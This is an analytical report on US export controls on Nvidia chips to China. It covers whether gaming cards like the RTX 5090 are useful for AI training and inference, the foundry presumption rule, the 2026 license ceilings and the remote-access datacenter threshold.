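Nvidia's legal case is that BIS published numerical limits and chose not to control chips below them. When it launched the RTX 4090 D, the company said that it had designed the card to comply fully with the controls and had consulted the US government during development. In its August 2026 report, Nvidia says it is incorrect to allege that it follows the letter of the rules but not their "spirit", or to suggest that its legitimate business relies on loopholes.

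Nvidia also has a commercial case against wider controls on gaming cards. It stores many of its products in Hong Kong and distributes them from there, so such controls could disrupt sales in the US and Europe as well as in China. Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long argued that the controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. By August 2026 Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's datacenter market, but it could still ship gaming and workstation GPUs there. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, writes that China has two ways to get Nvidia computing power: buying compliant cards and renting computing power abroad. This supports Nvidia's claim that the market is worth keeping, but it also gives BIS a reason to re-examine those cards.

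Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned companies at a defense forum in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a cutoff in a way that still let China do AI, she would control the new chip the next day. A few days later she said that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, as long as they weren't the most powerful ones. She objected to chips that met the limits but were still very useful for AI.

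The government has largely acted on that warning. The A800 lasted less than a year before BIS changed the thresholds, and the H20 lasted a little over a year before it needed a license. Nvidia complains that this makes development risky, because new controls may cover a product by the time it is ready to sell. That objection is fair when companies learn of a requirement by letter, but it is a weaker defense of the H20, because Raimondo had given her warning before Nvidia shipped the chip in volume.

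Building chips to American limits has caused Nvidia trouble in China as well. In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products. According to Nvidia, the regulator said this broke the conditions on which China had approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

BIS has been more tolerant of gaming cards just below the TPP limit. The RTX 4090 D was 2 percent under it, and BIS didn't lower the limit in response. The RTX 5090 D reportedly left the Chinese market because of its memory bandwidth, and its successor went on sale with the same TPP.

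## How well the label tracks usefulness for AI

The datacenter test is based on the assumption that chips sold for desktops matter less for large-scale AI than chips sold for datacenters. Whether that is true depends on the task. Training a large model from scratch, adapting an existing model (fine-tuning) and running a finished one (inference) have different hardware requirements, and gaming cards meet some of them well.

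### A gaming card beside datacenter chips

The table compares Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card with three of its datacenter products. The RTX 5090 and B200 belong to the same generation, and the H100 and H200 belong to an earlier one. All the figures except power come from *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* by Jiang, Glušac and colleagues (2026). TPP is the paper's figure for 8-bit speed multiplied by 8.

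| | RTX 5090 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 6,704 | 15,832 | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | 80 | 141 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,792 | 3,350 | 4,800 | 7,700 |
| Fastest link to another chip (GB/s each way) | 63 | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Power (watts) | 575 | 700 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | about $27,500 | about $35,000 | about $35,000 |

TPP understates the H200's advantage over the RTX 5090 for training. Training software usually keeps the running totals in its multiplications at 32-bit precision, and Nvidia halves the gaming card's 8-bit and 16-bit speeds in that mode. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists 419 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the RTX 5090 and 1,979 trillion for the H200. By those figures the H200 is 4.7 times as fast, while its TPP is only 2.4 times as high.

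A chip's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. Training requires storing the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, along with the values used to update them. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe*, put the total at 16 bytes per parameter for a common method. At that rate, an RTX 5090 has room to train a model with 2 billion parameters, and a B200 has room for one with about 11 billion, before counting intermediate results. Running a model takes less memory, usually 2 bytes per parameter or fewer. But a 70-billion-parameter model still needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and even when compressed to 4 bits it needs 35 gigabytes, more than one RTX 5090 can hold.

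Memory bandwidth matters most for inference. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters again. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, so an RTX 5090 can read it at most 112 times a second and an H200 300 times. Operators serve many users at once so that each reading produces more tokens. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the H200 as an H100 with better memory for inference. Memory bandwidth is also becoming scarcer relative to arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of datacenter GPUs takes more than twice as long to double as their 16-bit arithmetic speed.

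The speed of the links between chips matters when a job is too big for one chip. The three datacenter products use NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. The RTX 5090 uses the computer's standard expansion slot, which has a seventh of the H200's link speed and a fourteenth of the B200's. *LLMQ* (2025) explains that recent gaming cards also can't send data directly to each other through that slot, so the data must pass through the host computer.

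The RTX 5090 uses less power than the other chips, but it delivers only about 12 TPP per watt, compared with 23 for the H200 and 36 for the B200. Matching one B200's TPP takes more than five RTX 5090s, which together draw about 3,100 watts. The lower efficiency raises electricity costs and limits how much computing a building with a fixed power supply can support.

The gaming card's main advantage is its price, but that advantage has shrunk. At launch prices, the RTX 5090 supplies 419 trillion 8-bit operations per second for every $1,000, compared with 129 trillion for the B200. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026), the cheapest US listings were above $5,000 in September. At $5,000, the RTX 5090's figure falls to 168 trillion. In the slower mode used for training, it is 84 trillion, which is below the B200's 129 trillion. However, a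 Chinese company can't count on buying a B200 at its $35,000 launch price, because the exporter would need a US license. Downing reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for racks of the newer B300.

### Training from scratch

Luo, Cui and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, trained a language model with 2 billion parameters on RTX 5090s. They used 24 cards for the first 439 billion tokens and 96 cards for another 960 billion. The whole run took 17.6 days and 22,514 GPU-hours. On their 15 benchmarks, the model beat Qwen2-1.5B, an Alibaba model from 2024, and approached its successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

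The training run's reported computing cost of $6,900 assumes a rate of $0.31 an hour for each RTX 5090. That rate covers the team's own hardware and electricity, spread over five years, while the H200 comparison uses a public rental price of $4 an hour. On this basis the RTX 5090 gives about 2.7 times as much computing per dollar. Another 2026 study priced the card at $0.89 an hour. At that rate the run would cost about $20,000, and the RTX 5090 would give slightly less computing per dollar than the H200. The run is therefore good evidence that RTX 5090s can do this training, but weaker evidence that they are cheaper than H200s.

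The team also had to work around the slow connections between cards. The model was small enough that the team could avoid the method of dividing it across cards that needs the most communication. The team also changed Nvidia's software to remove some limits on communication between cards, which nearly doubled the speed at which eight cards in a server could combine their results. Even so, typical speed per card fell from 238 to 192 trillion operations per second when the team went from 24 cards to 96.

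The largest models are much harder to train this way. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, one copy of the data structures needed to train it fills about 6.5 terabytes. That takes at least 203 RTX 5090s in 26 eight-card servers, or 36 B200s in five servers, so the gaming cards would have to exchange data constantly across many more servers. Communication is a problem even with datacenter hardware. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes it as the main bottleneck in training a 70-billion-parameter model on a Swiss supercomputer, once the run was stable. After much tuning, the system kept about 80 percent of its efficiency at 4,096 GPUs.

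A buyer could try to make up for poor efficiency by using more cards. Meta's model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If 100,000 RTX 5090s each ran at the per-card speed the Tsinghua team measured on 96 cards, they would finish that training in about 23 days. If slow connections between the cards made them four times slower, which is only a guess, they would need about three months.

But Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months. At that pace, a leading model at the end of 2026 would need roughly 7 to 28 times as many operations, and the same 100,000 cards would take two to seven years to train it. A large stock of gaming cards could therefore reproduce an older leading model but couldn't keep up with new ones.

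### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses far less data than training from scratch, so fewer chips can do it. Luo, Gao and colleagues compared a server of eight RTX 4090s with one of eight A800s, the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China in 2022. The two chips have similar TPPs, but the A800 has more than three times as much memory and much faster links between chips. The team wrote software called RoundPipe, which keeps most of a model in the host computer's memory and sends each part to the next GPU in turn.

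The tests covered five models with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. With RoundPipe, the RTX 4090s reached at least 76 percent of the speed of the best existing software on the A800s. The RTX 4090s rented for $2.32 an hour, against $8.16 for the A800 server, so a dollar spent on them bought at least 2.7 times as much training.

The gaming cards did the same work as the A800s at a modest loss of speed, but part of this result comes from comparing new software with old. RoundPipe was also up to 1.47 times as fast as the existing software on the A800s, so the datacenter chips would regain some of their lead by using it. For the largest model, the team used a lighter method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Each test used a single server, which avoids slow connections between servers, and none included an H100 or newer chip.

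Memory in the host computer can make up for a GPU's limited memory if the user can wait. *MegaTrain* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model at 30 trillion operations per second on one RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 gigabytes of memory. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, that is about 360 tokens a second. At that rate, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would take about eight hours, and training from scratch on a trillion tokens would take about 88 years.

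### Running finished models

*BOute* (Jiang, Fu and Yoneki, 2026) compared 24 RTX 5090 gaming chips, which cost $21.36 an hour in total, with eight H100 datacenter chips, which cost $21.52. It ran two Llama 3.1 models on each set and measured the response time that 95 percent of answers stayed within. That time was about 1.5 times as long on the H100s as on the RTX 5090s for the model with 8 billion parameters, but half as long for the one with 70 billion.

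The gaming cards did worse in the second comparison although together they had more arithmetic speed, memory and memory bandwidth than the H100s. The small model fits on a single RTX 5090, so the cards can work independently. The large model needs at least five of them at 16 bits, and they must exchange results over slow links for every token. The best results in the same study came from using both kinds of chip, with six RTX 5090s running the small model for easy questions and ten H100s running the large one for hard questions. This was faster than the best arrangement of 12 H100s at the same cost, so a company with a datacenter might want gaming cards even when it can buy H100s.

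Jiang, Glušac and colleagues measured the effect of links more directly, on chips from Tenstorrent, where one of them works. They ran the chips with their own fast links and with simulated slow ones. Eight chips read a long prompt 5.8 times as fast as one chip with the fast links, but only 2.2 times as fast with the slow ones. Across three larger models, slow links cut output by between 23.5 and 67.4 percent. The Tenstorrent chips aren't gaming cards, but the team saw a similar problem on a server of eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, which also lack NVLink. When a model was split across all eight cards, communication took up half the time for each token.

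Limited memory is a bigger problem with long documents and conversations, because the model has to store data about everything it has read. From records of coding assistants at work, the same team estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model would need 22.6 gigabytes for this data at the peak of a typical session. One session in ten would need more than 73.9 gigabytes, over twice the RTX 5090's memory.

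For smaller models, one or two gaming cards can be enough for a business. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested four models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on three gaming cards, including the RTX 5090. They concluded that such cards could replace cloud services for most work at small and medium-sized companies, except for quick answers about long documents. A 4-bit number format produced 1.6 times the output of a 16-bit format, with a quality loss of 2 to 4 percent. They didn't test a datacenter chip, so their results don't show how gaming cards compare with one.

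### Gaming cards in Chinese datacenters

Chinese companies use desktop cards for AI, but public evidence of how widely they do so is poor. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the think tank IAPS, drew on news reports that Chinese workshops were adapting gaming cards for datacenters and that resellers were stockpiling them. IAPS judged that Chinese users were probably running small or moderate AI workloads on the cards. Reporters from the hardware outlet GamersNexus later visited businesses in the trade for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) and found repair shops that salvaged parts from restricted GPUs and modified them by hand.

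Reports from 2026 suggest conversion on a larger scale. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) summarizes a Tom's Hardware article of October 24, which estimated that workshops were converting thousands of RTX 5090s a day for AI servers. The estimate is based on a leaked video. Nvidia had reportedly stopped making the card, so the workshops couldn't keep up that rate for long.

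The most important report for the datacenter test is The Information's *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training*, which cites three people with direct knowledge. According to the article, ByteDance and other Chinese companies have found that they can train models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips. This is evidence that datacenter chips aren't the only ones useful for training in groups, but its strength depends on how large the models are and how much speed the companies lose.

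Sales figures are hard to interpret. The Tom's Hardware headline *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* refers to chips that comply with export controls, which could include datacenter products such as the H20. The reported orders for the RTX PRO 5500 are clearer because it is a workstation card. The two published accounts of how many Nvidia could supply imply between 39,000 and 300,000 cards. If each card had a TPP just below 4800, their combined TPP would equal that of about 12,000 to 91,000 H100s. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 H100s. Measured by TPP, even the lower figure would make a large AI cluster, though weak links between the cards would reduce its usefulness.

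### The dispute over whether the cards matter

Gupta and colleagues (2024) consider hardware controls futile because software keeps improving. They expected chip makers to keep producing cards for China's large gaming market that fall slightly below the export limits, and AI companies to keep buying them. They also pointed out that some of the gaming cards' limits on communication are set in Nvidia's software and can be removed by users.

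Their main example, however, was the H20, which has about a third of the TPP of the RTX 5090, a gaming card, but three times as much memory, more than twice the memory bandwidth, and fast links between GPUs. Tencent's training code also relied on direct communication between GPUs that Nvidia withholds from gaming cards. The example suggests that good memory and links can make up for slow arithmetic, which supports treating gaming cards as less useful for this work.

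The reply to the critics is that gaming cards become expensive to use at scale. IAPS interviewed experts and simulated how many cards Chinese buyers could collect by 2035. It estimated that a datacenter GPU would train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. Buyers could still collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. That would be enough to quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but not to keep up with the leading companies. IAPS also expected the stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips.

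A gaming card that is a third as fast as a datacenter GPU can still be worth buying. IAPS assumed that gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much, which would make them cheaper for the same amount of training, excluding the cost of servers, electricity and engineers. Late-2026 prices have removed much of that advantage. But a company that can't get enough datacenter chips may accept a higher cost, and the reported orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent suggest that some do.

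Software has also narrowed the gap since both reports appeared. RTX 4090s were 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast with RoundPipe as with the best earlier software on models of up to 32 billion parameters, a larger gain than on the A800s. This supports the critics' view that a fixed judgment about a chip's usefulness goes out of date. The software doesn't remove the gap for the largest models, which need more memory and communication than a single server can provide.

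Much of the disagreement is therefore about the purpose of the controls. Gaming cards are a limited threat if the aim is to keep Chinese companies from training the most advanced models, but a serious gap in the controls if the aim is to deny those companies useful AI. Less advanced models can still be useful for surveillance or military planning, two of the uses BIS cited in 2022.

### Where the label is a fair proxy

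The datacenter label is a fair proxy for a chip's usefulness in training the largest models and in running large ones, especially with long documents. Nvidia's main chips for this work combine large, fast memory with fast links between chips, and Nvidia sells that combination only for datacenters. The label is a poor proxy for usefulness in fine-tuning on one server, training small models, and running models that fit on one card. A company can fill a datacenter with gaming cards to run models that fit on one card and lose little, because each card can serve users independently.

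The label is also a poor guide to usefulness for datacenter products that lack those features. *Asuka-FM* (2026) compares the RTX 4090, a gaming card, with the A40, an older server card, for training an image-generation model. Each training step took 308 milliseconds on the RTX 4090 and 608 on the A40. The job needed only about 15 gigabytes of memory, so the A40's extra memory didn't help. The RTX 4090 has about 2.2 times the A40's TPP and was 1.97 times as fast, so TPP predicted the result well, while the label would have suggested that the slower card was more useful.

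The same problem affects the L4 server card, which needs a license for China, and the RTX 4080 gaming card, which is outside 3A090. Neither has NVLink. The L4 has more memory (24 gigabytes against 16), but the RTX 4080 has a higher TPP and more than twice the memory bandwidth. The L4's main advantages are that it draws only 72 watts, against 320 for the RTX 4080, and fits easily into a server. These make it cheaper to run in large numbers but not better for training large models.

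## Later rules that presume, measure or look at actual use

Since January 2025 BIS has issued three rules that depend less on how a vendor describes its product, though the datacenter test still affects all of them. One makes chip factories presume that advanced chips are for datacenters. Another caps speed and memory bandwidth for some sales to China. The most recent controls chips according to whom a datacenter serves.

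### Why BIS turned to chip factories

Many companies that design advanced chips don't own factories, so they send their designs to a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the silicon dies. The foundry or a separate packaging company then packages and tests the dies. A foundry that ships dies to another country is the exporter, so it has to know whether 3A090 covers them, but its customer knows much more about the chip's speed and purpose.

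In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that this warning sign was too narrow. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors reached the thresholds in 3A090. A customer could also order dies with just under that many transistors and hire another company to combine several in one package. Some contracts prevented foundries from examining a customer's design file, and even with the file, a foundry couldn't always work out a chip's performance.

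One such failure involved Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, chips that TSMC made for Sophgo were Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in a letter that Huawei had obtained millions of dies this way.

BIS therefore chose facts that are harder for a customer to misstate. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the company that packages the chip.

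### The presumption and the three ways to overcome it

The presumption covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors. (A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations.) A foundry or packager that exports such a chip must presume that it belongs in 3A090.a and that it is designed or marketed for datacenters. This initially applies to a phone or car processor just as it does to an AI accelerator. Because the presumption settles both the performance tier and the datacenter test, it also rules out the Note 2 exclusion and NAC.

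The January 2025 rule gives foundries and packagers three ways to overcome the presumption:

- an approved or authorized company designed the chip
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the transistor count is below the limit
- a packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and gives the same attestation

BIS initially approved 24 packaging companies and 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla. US agencies consider a company's export record, its ownership and its ability to prevent diversion before adding it to either list. Companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau or a D:5 country can't join. BIS reasoned that such companies might face pressure to give foundries false information.

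"Authorized" designers are companies that BIS hasn't vetted individually. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, which consist mainly of US allies and partners, and they can't have a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves. Every quarter, the foundry reports this information to BIS, along with the names and quantities of the products it sold them. The foundry also fills in a vetting form, answering questions such as whether the designer is a real business, whether it appears on a US screening list, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

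BIS meant this status to be temporary. At first, designers could hold it until April 13, 2026 without applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to December 31, 2026. After that, a designer must have applied to join the approved list, and its status lasts only 180 days from the application. BIS expected the extra time to lead to about 20 more approved designers.

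The other two routes depend on a limit that rises over time for chips without high-bandwidth memory:

| Date of export | Limit with high-bandwidth memory | Limit without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion transistors | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2029 onward | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS's explanation of the rule gives no higher figure for 2028, so a cautious foundry would go back to 30 billion that year.

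The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. Suppose a process fits 140 million transistors into a square millimetre. A die of 200 square millimetres counts as 28 billion transistors, which is below the limit, but two of them in one package count as 56 billion, which exceeds it. A single die of 240 square millimetres counts as 33.6 billion, which is too many in 2026 but acceptable in 2027 if the package has no high-bandwidth memory. The method assumes that designers fill the whole die as densely as the process allows, so it usually overstates the real number.

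At the same density, a die the size of the Nvidia L4's would count as having about 41 billion transistors, slightly above the highest limit. The L4 is one of the slower chips in the upper tier, with a TPP of 1940. BIS therefore seems to have set the limits near the point where a chip made on a recent process could enter that tier.

None of the three routes depends on how the designer markets its chip. If a start-up outside the approved and authorized groups designed a 45-billion-transistor processor for driverless cars, marketing it for that purpose wouldn't overcome the presumption. Unless the start-up got approved, the foundry would have to treat the chip as a datacenter product.

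Once the presumption is gone, the foundry classifies an approved designer's chip in the ordinary way, using the designer's figures for TPP and performance density and, where relevant, its account of the product's purpose. BIS vets the company and then largely accepts what it says about its chips. For example, Nvidia is on the list of approved designers, so its RTX 4080 can leave the foundry as a desktop product.

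The presumption also doesn't apply to boards and computers in 4A090 or in certain ".z" paragraphs, so it mainly affects shipments from a foundry to a designer or packager. A distributor selling finished gaming cards still applies the datacenter test.

### Uncertain enforcement and the November 2026 changes

In August 2026 Moolenaar asked the government to enforce the foundry rule. Tom's Hardware reported that the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but BIS and Morrison Foerster both say that announcement concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate rule BIS had published a day before the foundry rule. BIS also extended a deadline in the foundry rule in April 2026, which would have made little sense if it had abandoned the rule.

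Moolenaar still had a point, because the two rules worked together. The presumption puts a chip in 3A090.a, but whether it needs a license depends on the destination. The AI Diffusion Rule had made the license requirement worldwide. Once BIS stopped enforcing that rule, a foundry could argue that it was free to send dies to an unapproved designer in Singapore even if the presumption applied. The older requirement for Chinese-owned companies would stop a shipment to a shell company only if the foundry discovered who owned it. Moolenaar's letter complained of this ambiguity about unapproved designers outside China.

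The November 2026 rule addresses the problem by requiring a license for upper-tier chips going to Singapore and four other countries, and by closing the two packaging routes to many designers. The South Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that the routes are now closed to any designer that is located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

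Such a designer now has to be approved or authorized. A Singaporean company can't become authorized, because Singapore is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5, so the company must persuade BIS to add it to the approved list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the change would give the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. BIS wants to stop a scheme in which Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI processor into chips below the transistor limit, and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. An honest attestation from the packager wouldn't prevent this, because each chip would be below the limit.

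The change burdens small, law-abiding chip designers. According to 이, the packaging routes mainly served smaller companies that weren't on the approved list. Before November, Samsung could have packaged a 20-billion-transistor camera chip for a Malaysian start-up and attested to the count. Now the start-up needs approval first, however small its chip is. Korean companies fear losing business, since Samsung and five other Korean firms are among the 24 approved packagers.

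### Measured ceilings for sales to China

The January 2026 rule applies after a company has established that it needs a license to send a chip to China or Macau. Before the rule, BIS generally presumed that it would deny these applications. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

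The Bureau of Industry and Security named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The table uses the vendors' published speeds, without sparsity.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L40S | 5,864 | 864 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 7,700 | Presumption of denial |

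The H200 is about a quarter below each ceiling, while AMD's MI325X is only 0.4 percent below the TPP ceiling of 21,000. BIS seems to have chosen that number so that the MI325X would fall under it.

A chip has to be under both ceilings, whereas a chip below either threshold fell outside the 2022 definition. A chip built mainly for running models, with modest arithmetic speed but 7,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, would face a presumption of denial under this policy.

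Two conditions make it hard to design a chip to these ceilings for the Chinese market alone. The chip had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Total shipments to China and Macau also can't exceed half the number shipped to US customers for use in the United States, so a chip sold only in China would have an allowance of zero.

The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from chips for American customers. The Chinese buyer needs procedures to keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. The exporter has to name any remote users who will have access and are located in China or seven other listed places, or whose parent companies are based there.

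Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm the chip's capabilities. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It can test a sample of each batch, but it chooses the sample itself. It checks TPP, memory bandwidth, the amount of memory in the package, and the speed of the links to other chips. BIS sets ceilings on only the first two, but the other two give it information that TPP leaves out.

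A laboratory can repeat these measurements, but it could never measure whether a company "designed or marketed" a chip for datacenters. Other parts of the application still depend on the vendor's word. For example, only Nvidia knows in detail how it divides its orders at TSMC, so a statement about foundry capacity will be much harder for BIS to check than a bandwidth figure. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications.

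Exporters still use the datacenter test before the policy applies, to find out whether they need a license. An RTX 4080 falls outside 3A090, so its exporter doesn't need a laboratory test or have to report the chip's memory bandwidth. The L4 is slower but needs a license, and also an independent test if its exporter wants case-by-case review.

BIS justified the policy as a way to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It said the conditions on supply and foundry capacity would protect against China gaining more computing capability than the United States. It expected about 100 extra license applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they have some chance of approval.

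One objection is that the ceilings are very high. The TPP ceiling of 21,000 is more than four times the limit in Note 2, and the H200 has more than twice the memory bandwidth of any gaming card Nvidia has sold. In BIS's defense, approval isn't automatic, and the exporter must put American customers first. Those conditions limit how many chips China receives, but they don't make each chip less useful for AI.

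The rule also treats Chinese companies differently depending on where they are. BIS reviews an H200 sale to a company in Shanghai case by case but presumes denial for a sale to the same company's subsidiary in Germany. BIS also presumes denial for shipments to China from other countries, so an exporter has to bring chips made in Taiwan to the United States first. This lets American laboratories test the chips but adds a trip across the Pacific.

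### What the November 2026 rule replaced

The third rule takes up most of the interim final rule of November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. BIS uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in the rule wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because of Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "SI semiconductor" is the same kind of chip as before, not a more capable one.

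The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule had a worldwide license requirement with exceptions for low-risk sales. It would also have limited the total TPP that some countries could receive and controlled the weights of certain advanced AI models, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Its text stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

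Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept two parts of the old structure: the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, and License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing. The exception lets companies send chips to private businesses outside Macau and the D:5 countries for development, production or storage. It matters more now that Malaysia is on the license list, because it could cover chips sent there for packaging. Under the January 2025 foundry rule, upper-tier chips qualify only if an approved or authorized company designed them.

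The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put on that list, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that countries tolerating evasion of the rule might face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

### The control on datacenters that serve Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud wasn't subject to the EAR. The customer received the results of a calculation without the chip being moved.

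The new section 744.24 reaches remote use by controlling the chip's delivery to the datacenter. Someone who wants to export a chip to a foreign datacenter, or transfer one within a foreign country, can work through the control like this:

1. Check whether the item is covered. The control applies to chips in 3A090.a and .b, the boards and computers that contain them, and related software and technology.
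2. Find out whether the datacenter will give computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau or a D:5 country.
3. Add up the TPP available to those companies. If it is no more than 12,000,000, stop.
4. Check whether the use is a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses products for an online shopper or posts for a social media user. If so, this control doesn't require a license.
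5. Otherwise, apply for a license, which BIS reviews case by case.

The requirement applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the datacenter's plans. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by refusing to ask. BIS expects chip exporters, foundries and datacenters to investigate their customers' owners.

Chips already in place can also come under the control. If a Malaysian datacenter starts with local customers and later rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese company, the operator or owner needs a license at that point. A datacenter that already provided this much before the rule has until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to obtain a license if it wants to continue. An operator can't avoid the requirement by putting American chips into a foreign-made machine. The EAR normally exempt foreign products that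 contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster reports that this exemption doesn't apply here.

The Bureau of Industry and Security called the control "a logical extension" of the existing requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies. It argued that Chinese companies could use rented computing power to train and run models that help develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. Controlling ownership alone makes little sense, because a rented chip is as useful for these purposes as an owned one.

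### How many cards reach the threshold

A license application under the EAR's earlier text gave the aggregate TPP of an item, which the applicant calculated by adding the TPP of each chip, as CustomsMobile records. If the new control uses the same method, an H200 with a TPP of 15,832 gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A datacenter would therefore pass the threshold with 758 H200s, which would need 95 eight-chip servers. It would also pass with 1,790 RTX 5090 gaming cards, which have a TPP of 6,704 each.

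| Card | TPP | Cards needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Does 3A090 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 2,527 | No |

These numbers are small compared with the largest AI clusters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 H100s, which have the same TPP as the H200, so the threshold of 758 chips is about one twenty-first the size of that cluster. Meta reported speeds of around 400 trillion operations per second per chip. At that rate, 758 chips would take about four years to do the same training.

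The threshold is therefore low if BIS only wants to stop Chinese companies from training leading models on rented chips. It is easier to defend for other purposes, because the same 758 chips could run finished models for many users or train smaller ones. BIS says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them.

### Whether gaming cards count

Because Note 2 removes the RTX 5090 D from 3A090, an exporter could send any number of these cards to a datacenter in Thailand that serves a Chinese company, and section 744.24 wouldn't require a license.

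This is an odd result for a rule about use. The cards would be outside the control even if everyone involved knew they were going into a datacenter and the operator advertised them to Chinese AI companies, because Nvidia didn't design or market them for datacenters. If Nvidia marketed a card with the same chip and speed for servers, 2,527 of them would be enough to require a license.

The threshold is harder to apply to datacenters that mix H200s with gaming cards. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 700 H200s, with a total TPP of about 11.1 million, and 1,000 RTX 5090 Ds, with another 4.75 million. If the gaming cards count, the total is about 15.8 million and the operator can't receive more H200s for this customer without a license. If they don't count, the customer is still below the 12,000,000 threshold.

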